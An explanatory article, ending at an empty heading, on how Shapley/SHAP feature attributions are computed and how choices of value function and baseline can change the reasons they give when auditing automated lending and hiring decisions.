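# Can Shapley feature attributions support audits of automated lending and hiring decisions?

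## How a Shapley value divides a model's score among features

A Shapley feature attribution is one feature's share of a statistical model's output for one person. A feature is an input to the model, such as card utilization (how much of a credit limit the person is using) or the length of an employment gap. Lenders compute attributions for models that predict whether an applicant will repay, and the same calculation works on models that score job candidates. The usual tool is SHAP, a family of software methods introduced in 2017. Lenders, employers and auditors tend to read a ranking of features by attribution as a list of reasons.

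Suppose a regulator investigates a refused loan or a rejected job application, and the firm provides such a ranking. For the loan, a recent delinquency comes first, followed by high utilization and a short credit history. Whether the regulator can safely read this list as a loan officer's reasons for the refusal, with the weightiest first, depends on how the firm calculated the numbers. For a model with three features, anyone can follow the arithmetic by hand.

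### Scores, log-odds and cutoffs

A credit model turns an applicant's features into a score. In many models the score is the log-odds of default, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability that the applicant defaults. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, and each further unit multiplies the odds of default by about 2.7. Modellers like this scale because evidence adds up on it. In logistic regression, the traditional method of credit scoring, the log-odds are a constant plus a weighted sum of the features:

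$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j \beta_j x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the applicant's value for feature j and $\beta_j$ is the model's weight for that feature. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, built a model of this kind from a file of 39,239 consumer loans and took each product $\beta_j x_j$ as that feature's contribution. They built a second model from the same loans with gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The second model has no such weights, because the effect of one feature can depend on the value of another. They used SHAP for this model.

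A cutoff turns a score into a decision. A lender that refuses everyone with a default probability above 20% would refuse the same people if it set the cutoff at log-odds of −1.39. Hiring scores work in much the same way. The *Explainability Statement* (2022) from Hirevue, which sells automated assessment of job interviews, sets out three tiers: 67–100%, 36–66% and 0–33%. A recruiter advances candidates in the top tier and puts on hold or rejects those in the lowest. Candidates at 32% and 5% therefore land in the same tier, although their scores, which an attribution would divide, are far apart.

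### From dividing profits to dividing a score

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in the early 1950s as a game-theoretic way to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the people who cooperate. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. If the employees arrive one at a time, each employee's Shapley value is the average change in profit when that person comes in, taken over every possible order of arrival. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, called this value a measure of a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

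To apply this to a model, put features in the place of employees and the score in the place of profit. Let N be the set of all n features, and let $v(S)$ be the output when only the features in the group S are known. The rule that supplies $v(S)$ for every possible group is the value function. The attribution of feature i is then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

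The bracketed term is what feature i adds when it joins the group S. The fraction in front is the proportion of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The members of S can arrive in |S|! different orders, and the features after i can arrive in (n−|S|−1)! orders.

### A refused applicant

Suppose a lender's model gives an approved reference profile log-odds of default of −6, a probability of about 0.25%. A new applicant differs from that profile in three ways: high card utilization (A), a short credit history (B) and a recent missed payment (C). A and B together add 4 to the log-odds, but either one alone adds nothing. C adds 3 whether or not A and B are present. The applicant has all three, so the log-odds are −6 + 4 + 3 = 1, a 73% probability of default. The lender refuses the application because that is well above any cutoff a lender would be likely to set.

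To treat a feature as known, feed the model the applicant's value for it; to treat it as unknown, feed the model the reference profile's value. The output stays at −6 with no features known, with A alone or with B alone. It is −3 with C alone, and still −3 with C and just one of the other two. With A and B it is −2, and with all three it is 1. Three features can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
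|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| C, B, A | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The formula gives the same figures by weighting what a feature adds to each group of other features. Feature A adds 4 when it joins B, a case with weight 1/6, and 4 when it joins B and C, a case with weight 1/3. It adds nothing in the other cases, so its attribution is 4 × 1/6 + 4 × 1/3 = 2.

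The delinquency has the largest attribution, 3, and utilization and credit history have 2 each. Utilization adds 4 when the short history is already in place and 0 when it is not, so its attribution of 2 is an average that matches its contribution in none of the six orders. If the applicant changed one feature at a time, bringing utilization down to the reference level would lower the log-odds from 1 to −3, a fall of 4, while clearing the delinquency would lower them to −2, a fall of 3. The top-ranked feature is therefore not the one whose removal would help the applicant most. Both calculations are correct, but the attribution averages a feature's contribution over all the orders, while changing one feature at a time measures its contribution only in orders where it comes last.

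### What the axioms prove

The case for averaging rests on four conditions that a fair division should meet, the Shapley axioms.

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the whole difference between the output with every feature known and the output with none, $\sum_i\phi_i=v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. In the example 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, the distance from −6 to 1.
- Symmetry: if $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S\cup\{j\})$ for every group S that contains neither i nor j, then $\phi_i=\phi_j$. Two features that always add the same amount get the same share.
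- Dummy: if $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every group S, then $\phi_i=0$. A feature that never adds anything gets nothing.
- Linearity: if one value function is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs, $\phi_i(v+u)=\phi_i(v)+\phi_i(u)$.

Shapley listed three axioms because he combined efficiency and dummy into one. The formula above is the only one that satisfies them, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* states.

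The example shows why. Without the constant −6, its value function is the sum of two pieces, one worth 4 when A and B are both present and one worth 3 when C is present. In the first piece, C is a dummy and gets 0, while A and B are symmetric and must share the 4 equally. In the second, A and B are dummies and C gets the whole 3. By linearity, we can add the results for the two pieces, which gives 2 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C without averaging over orders. The general proof works in a similar way, since every value function is a sum of pieces that each depend on the joint presence of one group of features.

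All of the axioms are needed. An analyst who always added A first, then B, then C would report shares of 0, 4 and 3. These add up to 7, a dummy feature would still get nothing, and the method is linear. The method violates only symmetry, because A and B play identical parts in the model but receive different shares.

Shapley's 1953 proof of the theorem covered only superadditive games, in which two separate groups never lose by joining forces. A credit model can easily break that condition, for instance when two features record the same missed payment and the second adds little to the first. *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* later gave a simpler proof that holds for every value function. An auditor usually examines one applicant, and therefore one value function $v$. Neyman's *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (1989) showed that the axioms still determine a single division for that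 $v$, provided they are applied to both $v$ and the smaller games inside it.

### What the axioms leave open

The axioms can't be applied until someone defines $v$. In the company example, $v$ is the profit the firm makes with a given group of employees, which is a fact about the world. A trained model does not come with such a function, because it requires a value for every feature and has no output for an applicant whose utilization is known but whose other features are not. Chen and colleagues point out that machine-learning models are not coalitional games by default, so the analyst has to build a game out of the model before there is anything to divide.

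A second analyst could build a different table. This analyst might believe that people with high utilization tend to be riskier in other respects too, and so enter −3 for A alone where the first analyst entered −6. The other seven entries stay the same here to keep the arithmetic short. The attributions are now 3 for utilization, 1.5 for credit history and 2.5 for the delinquency. They still add up to 7 and satisfy all four axioms. The model, the applicant and the refusal are the same, but utilization, not the delinquency, now has the largest attribution. The uniqueness theorem applies to each table separately, so both analysts could correctly cite it for their own attributions.

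In practice, people disagree about how to fill in the features treated as unknown, whose profile to compare the applicant with, and whether $v$ should measure log-odds, probability or the decision itself. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) lists several published methods that all compute Shapley values but give different results because they define $v$ differently. The paper also distinguishes the value function, which the axioms constrain, from the model, which the person reading the ranking wants to understand. A guarantee such as the dummy axiom applies to the model only if the value function preserves it, and some value functions do not.

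They concluded that the variety of methods leaves the uniqueness result "meaningless". That goes too far as a criticism of the theorem itself. If two analysts agree on $v$ and compute exactly, they must get the same attributions, so when their rankings differ, an auditor knows to look for the cause in the value function or the estimation. The criticism does seem fair when applied to how people cite the theorem. A firm that defends its ranking as the only one consistent with the fairness axioms has justified the method of division but not the table of values it was applied to.

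### How SHAP became the common tool

Researchers were applying Shapley's formula to predictions well before SHAP. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) counted three earlier methods that did so, one that retrained the model on every subset of the features and two that relied on sampling. They showed that these three belonged to the same class as three newer techniques that had been developed separately. The newer techniques included LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single prediction, and DeepLIFT, which compares a neural network's output with its output on a reference input. All six explain a prediction as a constant plus one contribution per feature. Lundberg and Lee argued that, within this class, only the Shapley formula has three properties they thought desirable. The constant and the contributions add up to the prediction, a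 missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before.

Lundberg and Lee stated the theorem "for a given simplified input mapping", their term for the rule that turns a list of present and absent features into something the model can evaluate. The founding paper therefore already included the dependence on a value function. It also wrongly claimed that symmetry follows from the other properties. Sundararajan and Najmi gave a counterexample in which a model multiplies three features, all equal to 1. A method that always adds the features in one fixed order gives all the credit to the last, while Shapley's formula gives a third to each. The uniqueness claim therefore needs symmetry as a separate condition, though the error doesn't affect the software, which computes the Shapley formula anyway.

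The practical obstacle had been the amount of computation. An exact calculation needs a value for every possible group of features. Three features form 8 groups, but the 24 features in Geng and colleagues' loan file form nearly 17 million. Lundberg and Lee proposed a weighted regression that estimates all the attributions at once from a limited number of groups, along with faster methods for particular types of model. They released the code as a free package, and others extended it and built related tools. By 2022, Chen and colleagues could describe 24 distinct algorithms for computing Shapley attributions.

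The best figures on use come from British finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports responses from 118 firms to a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority. Of those already using AI, 81% used some explanation method, and 64% named Shapley additive explanations (SHAP), second only to feature importance rankings at 72%. Gradient boosting, the kind of model lenders most need help explaining, was the most common type, at 32% of all reported uses. The survey covered uses from fraud detection to customer service, so it does not show how many lenders explain refusals with SHAP, and it did not cover employers outside finance. The figures are also two years old. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), the next survey was due to close on 31 July 2026, with results expected by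 the end of the year.

Geng and colleagues report that credit lenders have widely adopted SHAP and similar methods to interpret their models. They also tested how well large language models could rank the features behind a credit prediction. For the gradient-boosted model, they graded the answers against the SHAP ranking, which is a small sign of SHAP's standing. They add that such attributions do not by themselves establish that a lender has met its legal duties.

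### Three questions an auditor may bring

People want explanations of a model for different reasons. *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), lists three concerns of financial supervisors: that nobody can critically assess a model's results, that unlawful discrimination goes undetected, and that customers cannot learn how a firm reached its decision. The same concerns arise in audits of lending and hiring.

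Which reasons counted in the firm's decision to reject an applicant, and so should be the ones it gives that person? Does the system discriminate, either by treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as sex or race, or by applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group more than others? Does the model predict what its owner says it predicts, using the features the owner has documented?

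## Three ways to remove a feature from the calculation

An analyst who treats a feature as unknown still has to give the model some value for it, and there are three main ways to choose one. In the formulas below, f is the model, S is the set of known features, $x_S$ is the applicant's own values for those features, and $\bar{S}$ is the set of unknown features.

The simplest method copies the absent values from one chosen profile, $x'$:

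$$v(S)=f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar{S}})$$

This is the single-baseline value function, and it produced the table for the refused loan applicant. The marginal value function replaces the one profile with many. It takes the absent values from one person after another in a data set, whatever the applicant's known values are, and averages the model's outputs:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar{S}})\bigr]$$

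Here X is a person drawn at random. Marginal attributions are therefore the average of the single-baseline attributions over everyone in the data, and they depend on who those people are. The conditional value function averages only over people who share the applicant's known values:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

Suppose we know only that a borrower's card utilization is 90%. The marginal version combines this with the payment records of all borrowers, while the conditional version uses only the payment records of borrowers who are also at 90%. The two versions give the same result when the features are independent, but features in credit and employment records rarely are. Many authors call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational", and a firm's documentation may use either pair of names.

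### A hiring score and an employment gap

Suppose a hiring model's score is 100 minus the number of months in the applicant's employment gap, and higher scores are better. The employer records sex, but the model does not use it as an input. Half the applicants are men with 2-month gaps and half are women with 8-month gaps, so the men score 98, the women score 92, and the average is 95. An analyst wants to explain one woman's score. Her attributions must add up to 92 − 95 = −3, and a negative attribution counts against her.

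Both versions give 95 when neither feature is known and 92 when the gap is known, with or without sex. They differ only when sex alone is known. The marginal version then draws her gap from all applicants, including men, and the output stays at 95. The conditional version draws it from women, who all have 8-month gaps, and the output falls to 92. So in the marginal version, the gap lowers the output by 3 in either order and sex never changes it, which gives −3 for the gap and 0 for sex. In the conditional version, whichever feature is added first lowers the output by 3 and the other changes nothing, so averaging the two orders gives −1.5 for each.

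The marginal answer of 0 correctly describes the program, because changing the sex field does not change the score. It does not mean that women do as well as men, since they score 6 points lower. The conditional answer of −1.5 reflects what an observer could predict, because someone who learns only that the applicant is a woman should expect a score of 92 rather than 95. It does not mean that the model takes sex into account.

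Now suppose a second employer's model ignores the gap and simply gives every man 98 and every woman 92. Each applicant gets the same score from both models, but the attributions for the woman can differ:

| Value function | First model: gap | First model: sex | Second model: gap | Second model: sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single baseline (a man with a 2-month gap) | −6 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Marginal | −3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
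| Conditional | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The conditional version gives both models the same attributions because it evaluates them only on applicants in the data, whom the two models score identically. The other two versions can distinguish the models, but only by using their scores for a woman with a 2-month gap, and the data include no such applicant.

### What the software computes

The original SHAP paper defined its attributions with conditional averages but approximated them with marginal ones because conditional averages are hard to compute. Most routines still use this approximation. In the 2022 inventory by Chen and colleagues, KernelSHAP (the weighted regression that works for any model), LinearSHAP, DeepSHAP and interventional TreeSHAP are all marginal, while DeepLIFT uses a single baseline. Conditional attributions usually require a more specialised package, such as shapr.

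Path-dependent TreeSHAP, a further option for gradient-boosted trees, needs no background data. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. Chen and colleagues class this as a biased estimate of the conditional version, but it can behave much more like the marginal one. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the method cannot credit features the trees never split on, because the trees hold no information about them. A tree fitted to the first hiring model would split only on the gap, so path-dependent TreeSHAP would give −3 for the gap and 0 for sex. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) found in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that the method roughly tracked the marginal values on survey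 data about drug use. Even if a manual calls it "conditional", it could easily fail to show an auditor a hidden link with sex.

A firm that tells an auditor only "we used TreeSHAP" has not identified its value function, which may depend on whether someone gave the software background data. According to SHAP's documentation, its tree routine has defaulted since version 0.47 to "auto", which means marginal if the user supplies background data and path-dependent otherwise. The tree routine in shapiq, a separate package, defaults to path-dependent. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) describes recent TreeSHAP releases as defaulting to marginal, which for SHAP is right only when the user supplies the data.

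### Credit for features the model does not use

Sundararajan and Najmi collected cases in which the conditional version gives half the credit to a feature the model doesn't use, which looks like a mistake. In one, the model's output is y², and a second feature, x, has no effect on it. Nearly everyone in the data has x = 1 and a y of 1 or 2, so the average output is about 2.5. A rare person with x = 5 and y = 5 gets an output of 25. The conditional version splits the excess of 22.5 equally, 11.25 to each feature, because nobody else has either value and knowing either one identifies this person.

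With sparse data, this can happen to every feature at once. Suppose each of an applicant's values is unique in the file, as incomes and balances recorded to the penny may well be. Whichever feature comes first then narrows the comparison to the applicant alone and gets credit for the whole difference, and the rest get none. Averaged over all orders, every feature gets an equal share, however the model uses it. Sundararajan and Najmi note that a tiny amount of random noise in the data can cause this. An analyst can average over people with similar values instead of identical ones, but when Sundararajan and Najmi tried two definitions of "similar", a tenth and a fifth of a standard deviation, the attributions changed.

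They also fitted a linear model to the records of 442 diabetes patients. The fitting method kept three of the ten features (body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement) and gave the other seven a weight of zero. The conditional version still gave all seven non-zero attributions. The single-baseline version gave them attributions of zero, because swapping the value of an unused feature cannot change the output.

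Another of their examples shows that a feature's conditional attribution can have the opposite sign to its effect on the output, which matters to anyone looking for adverse factors. The model is 100x + y, and the data hold three equally common records: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising y always raises the output, yet the conditional attribution of y is about +16 for the person at (1, 0) and about −8 for the person at (1, 1). Having y = 1 makes it more likely that x is 0, which lowers the expected output, and the method attributes that drop to y. A lender using conditional attributions could therefore list as a reason for refusal something that had improved the applicant's score.

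The sparse-data result is an estimation problem that better estimators can avoid. Unused features can still receive credit even without estimation error, as they do in the hiring example, where every probability is known exactly.

### True to the model or true to the data

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues from such cases that the conditional version measures the wrong thing. The paper distinguishes a person's real attribute from the number entered into the model. The inputs cause the output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world. To measure one input's contribution, an analyst should set it to the applicant's value and leave the others at their usual distribution, as the marginal formula does. The conditional version also adjusts the others to what one would expect given that value, so the input's attribution includes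 some of their effects. The paper therefore defends the shortcut in the SHAP software and rejects the theory behind it.

Janzing and colleagues supported the argument with experiments on linear models, where the marginal attributions came closer to the true contributions. But they defined a feature's true contribution as its weight times its distance from the average, $\beta_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j])$, which is what the marginal formula gives for any linear model. That definition almost guaranteed the result, so the case for marginal attributions depends on the causal argument.

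Frye and colleagues take the opposite side. They trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. Averaged over the data, the marginal attribution of sex fell to zero in the second network, while the conditional attributions of the two networks were similar. Frye and colleagues regard the zero as a failure because the networks treat people almost identically. Someone who wants to know which inputs the second network uses could call it correct. The same disagreement applies to the two hiring models, whatever weight a court would give either number in a discrimination case.

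Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional attributions depends on the purpose. Their first test used a logistic regression that predicted default on loans from the peer-to-peer site LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the features by attribution and set up to ten of them to their average values, one at a time in ranked order. Following the marginal ranking lowered the log-odds of default far more than following the conditional one. Their second test used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. The conditional ranking found more of the 40. The fitted model had picked a few genes from each correlated group, and the conditional version also gave credit to the others in the group.

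The loan test favours the marginal version partly because it uses logistic regression, where the log-odds are linear in the features. The marginal attribution of a feature is therefore exactly the amount by which the log-odds fall when that feature is set to its average. This is not guaranteed for tree models, and for the refused loan applicant, clearing the top-ranked feature was not the most useful change. The gene test has a different limitation, which is that the conditional version was only one way to account for the structure of the data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues found that a model trained to spread its weights over correlated genes did about as well with marginal attributions, and that it took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

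Their view that each version answers a different question has held up fairly well. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy with a reporting checklist, makes the same distinction. The first question is how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to its baseline value, and the second is how the expected prediction changes when the feature is observed. The paper describes the value function as often the most consequential modelling choice in a Shapley attribution. In an audit of one firm's model, people who ask why a score came out as it did usually mean the first question. The second is useful for finding features that stand in for a missing one. Chen, Janizek and colleagues left body mass index out of a model of mortality among 25,535 people, and the conditional version still gave it credit. They suggest using this to detect reliance on an excluded sensitive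 characteristic, but concede that ordinary correlation analysis can also do this.

Kumar and colleagues are less comfortable with choosing by purpose and call the decision a "catch-22". They object to the conditional version partly because it can credit any feature someone chooses to list, so the analyst has to decide which ones to include. In the hiring example, that decision can change which feature ranks first. Suppose the woman also lacks a certificate, which lowers her score by 2 points relative to the average, and that having one is unrelated to sex or gaps. If the analyst lists only the gap and the certificate, the conditional attributions are −3 and −2, so the gap ranks first. If the analyst also lists sex, the gap and sex get −1.5 each and the certificate ranks first with −2, even though the model and the applicant are the same. The marginal ranking puts the gap first in both cases.

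### Applicants who cannot exist

The other half of the catch-22 is that the marginal version mixes one person's values with another's, so it can evaluate the model on combinations that never occur. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, in which a person whose marital status is "never married" is assigned the relationship "husband". Such combinations are almost certain when a formula links the features. If a credit model uses debt, income and the ratio of the two, a marginal calculation will combine the applicant's debt and income with another person's ratio.

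Nobody trained the model on such people or checked its predictions for them, so those predictions may be close to arbitrary, but they still enter the attribution. Frye and colleagues measured how often this leads to wrong attributions in a case where they knew the right answer. They generated 10,000 records with 20 features each. In the normal records all the features agreed apart from noise, and in the 1% that were outliers the first five disagreed with the rest. A model learned to separate the two kinds perfectly. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest attributions to those five features. The marginal version failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, and the conditional version failed far less often. This experiment is hard on marginal attributions because the model's task was to detect odd combinations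 of features, and the marginal calculation creates such combinations. The result is probably relevant to fraud screens, which do similar work, and less so to an ordinary default model.

Impossible combinations of feature values cannot affect the result when the model's output is a sum of separate curves, one per feature, $f(x)=\sum_j g_j(x_j)$. Adding feature $i$ to any group then changes the marginal value function by $g_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}[g_i(X_i)]$. The other features' terms cancel, so it doesn't matter whether the combined values could occur in one person. Logistic regression has this form when explained on the log-odds scale, but boosted trees that combine features within a tree generally do not.

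One reply to the objection is to use the conditional version and estimate it well. Frye and colleagues proposed doing this with either a generative model that fills in plausible values for the absent features or a second model trained to predict the original model's output when some features are missing. Chen and colleagues consider these the most promising approaches in their survey, but warn that the estimates are hard to check because the true conditional averages are known only for artificial data. As of September 2026, *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* reports that two leading packages still gave no confidence intervals with established coverage for conditional importances across a whole data set.

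Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, tried to keep the causal logic of the marginal version without its impossible people. Their method, ManifoldShap, sets the known features as an intervention would, then averages only over the resulting records that fall inside a region Z of realistic ones:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\,X\in Z\bigr]$$

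The "do" means that the analyst sets the value rather than observing it. Taufiq and colleagues report that the method is less sensitive to correlations than earlier versions that stay within realistic data. But when two features always vary together, it can't separate their contributions. In the hiring example, setting sex to "woman" and discarding unrealistic records leaves only records with 8-month gaps, and the attributions are again −1.5 and −1.5.

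### Causal and grouped variants

Another approach is to specify how the features came to be related. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) does this for a linear model with two features. If the features share a common cause, the causal attributions equal the marginal ones, and if each feature influences the other, they equal the conditional ones. If one feature causes the other, the attributions follow a separate formula. Suppose that sex affects the length of employment gaps because women take more parental leave. Setting sex to "woman" then also sets the gap to 8 months, and each feature gets −1.5. The method in *Asymmetric Shapley values* also drops the symmetry axiom and adds causes to the calculation only before their effects. Sex then gets the whole −3 and the gap gets 0, even though the model does not have sex as an input.

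These methods need a causal diagram, and Chen and colleagues observe that nobody has one in the vast majority of applications. *Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to infer the diagram from the data with a causal discovery algorithm. That would not help much with the hiring data, since a correlation between two features does not show which one influences the other. *RelShap* (2026) needs only the formulas by which some features determine others, which a firm ought to know for its own inputs. In its example of a linear model with two features, the method moves half of the derived feature's marginal attribution to the feature it is derived from.

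Grouping features avoids the problem but gives less detail. If the analyst treats gap and sex as a single item that is either wholly known or wholly unknown, the item gets −3 in both the marginal and the conditional version. The two versions agree whenever the groups are independent of one another, and a marginal calculation then never separates values that belong together. But the auditor can't tell how much each feature inside the group contributed, and with gap and sex in one group, that may be what the auditor needs to know.

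### Problems that remain under any rule

Some recent objections apply even when the choice between marginal and conditional makes no difference. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) presents models in which a feature that determines the prediction gets an attribution of zero while irrelevant features do not. For example, a model might return 1 for any applicant with a licence, 2 for those without a licence who pass a test, and −2 for those without a licence who fail it. Half of applicants hold a licence and half pass the test, independently. For an applicant who has a licence and passes the test, the licence alone guarantees the output of 1. The average output is 0.5, which rises to 1 if only the licence is known and to 1.5 if only the test result is known. The licence therefore adds 0.5 when it comes first and subtracts 0.5 when it comes second. These average to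 an attribution of 0, so the test gets the whole 0.5 difference between the prediction and the average output.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced it. SHAP attributions for one person fail this test if the model could be a decision tree of any size, but pass it if the tree must be shallow. An auditor therefore needs to know something about the model as well as the value function, such as how many features the model can combine. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching a card to the explanation that would list which intuitive readings of marginal SHAP values are valid for that model.

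Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight Shapley versions in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. The versions fell into families that ranked features alike, and attributions from an all-zero baseline did not agree with those that drew absent values from real data. None of the eight made reviewers more accurate than having no explanation, but explanations consistently made them more confident. This suggests that a reviewer's confidence in a ranking is a poor guide to whether the firm chose the right value function. However, the reviewers were judging individual cases, not auditing a model, so the study does not show that an auditor can ignore that choice.

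## Whom the applicant is compared with

Two analysts can agree on the value function and still disagree about whose values should replace the unknown ones. This choice of baseline can reverse a ranking even in a plain linear model, where no feature interacts with another. Suppose a lender's model has two features:

$$\text{log-odds of default}=-4+0.04\times\text{utilization (\%)}+1\times\text{late payments}$$

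An applicant with 80% utilization and two late payments scores −4 + 3.2 + 2 = 1.2, which corresponds to a 77% probability of default. The lender refuses everyone above 20%, so it turns this application down.

Each attribution is again the feature's weight times the applicant's distance from the baseline average. Suppose all applicants average 30% utilization and 0.5 late payments. Compared with them, the applicant's utilization contributes 0.04 × 50 = 2.0 and the late payments contribute 1.5. Applicants just above the passing mark average 60% utilization and 0.2 late payments, which gives them log-odds of −1.4, or a default probability just under 20%. Utilization contributes only 0.8 when the applicant is compared with this group, and the late payments contribute 1.8. People who barely pass tend to use a lot of their credit but pay on time, so high utilization does little to distinguish the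 applicant from them.

Switching the baseline from all applicants to those who just passed changes each feature's contribution by the same amount for everyone the model scores, because the applicant's own value cancels out of the change. Utilization loses 1.2 and late payments gain 0.3, so utilization loses 1.5 relative to late payments and can lose first place only if its lead was smaller than that. The applicant above had a lead of 0.5, so late payments overtake utilization. Someone with 95% utilization and one late payment has a lead of 2.1 against all applicants, so utilization stays first after the switch. The switch can also change a contribution's sign. For a refused applicant with 50% utilization and two late payments, utilization contributes +0.8 against all applicants and −0.4 against those who just passed, so the same balance first counts against the applicant and then in their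 favour.

The cancellation holds for any model that is a sum of curves, one per feature. When features interact, the change differs from person to person, so an auditor has to recalculate each case.

### The usual baselines

The table lists the usual comparisons, the question each is used to answer, and the resulting attributions for the applicant at 80% and two late payments. The reference profiles are hypothetical.

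| Baseline | Question | Profile (utilization, late payments) | Utilization | Late payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | What makes this applicant riskier than a typical one? | 30%, 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| All approved applicants | What separates this applicant from the people the lender accepts? | 25%, 0.3 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Approved applicants near the cutoff | What separates this applicant from people who only just passed? | 60%, 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
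| Similar approved applicants | Why did the lender refuse this applicant but approve people much like them? | 15%, 2 | 2.6 | 0 |
| An ideal profile | How far does this applicant fall short of the best? | 0%, 0 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| The nearest point on the cutoff | What is the smallest change that would have led to approval? | depends on the units | 1.0 or 1.5 | 1.6 or 1.1 |

A comparison with all applicants includes other people the lender refused, which can hide a weakness that many applicants share. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2021) gives an artificial example with two features. One feature counted in a refused applicant's favour when the applicant was compared with the training data, because the applicant's value was better than usual. The same feature was the main reason for the refusal when the applicant was compared with similar people whom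 the model approved. The comparison with the training data may be useful to a developer, but the applicant learns little from it about what prevented approval.

"Approved applicants" can also mean two things. Albini and colleagues distinguish records the model would approve from records with a good actual outcome, such as a repaid loan. The two groups differ when the model makes mistakes.

In the row for similar approvals, the late payments get zero attribution because the approved people most like this applicant also have two late payments. They were approved because their utilization is 15%. Nobody in the group can have the applicant's 80% utilization, since at that level this model refuses even a person with no late payments. In any model, under the single-baseline and marginal value functions, a feature's attribution is zero if everyone in the baseline shares the applicant's value for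 it.

Albini and colleagues favour comparing rejected applicants with similar approved ones because the results should help people reverse a refusal. They tested this on two sets of loan data and one of wine ratings, using the 100 nearest records on the other side of the cutoff as the baseline. For up to 4,000 rejected cases in each set, they simulated changing the top-ranked features until the decision flipped, and measured how much change it took. In all three sets, this baseline more often led to the smaller change. However, it also came with advice tailored to each case on whether to raise or lower each feature, while the other baselines gave everyone the same directions, so some of the advantage may come from the advice.

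In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, a paper from the bank Wells Fargo, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) report that lenders often compare applicants with an ideal profile, whose features are at or near their maximum values. Nair and colleagues consider a percentile such as the median more reasonable, though their method accepts any reference. Some analysts set every feature to zero, which makes an odd reference in credit data because it combines the best possible record of late payments with about the worst possible income. In the case reviews by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, the odds that a reviewer rated an explanation as clear were 43% below average with the all-zero reference.

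Finding the point on the cutoff nearest to a refused applicant, which sounds like the most helpful comparison, requires someone to decide how much utilization counts as much as one late payment. If 20 percentage points do, the nearest passing profile has about 55% utilization and 0.4 late payments, and late payments rank first, 1.6 to 1.0. If 30 points do, the profile has about 42% utilization and 0.9 late payments, and utilization ranks first, 1.5 to 1.1. Neither profile could belong to a real person, because nobody has a fraction of a late payment. Nair and colleagues add that the cutoff line is an estimate, and that a lender may struggle to explain to customers why each has a different reference point.

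They also suggest looking for the nearest point by changing only the features an applicant can readily change. If that means utilization alone, the nearest point here is 15% utilization with two late payments, the same as for similar approvals. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out that features often can't change separately. An applicant who moves to a better-paid job raises their income but resets their length of employment, and may still be rejected.

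### How often the leading reason changes

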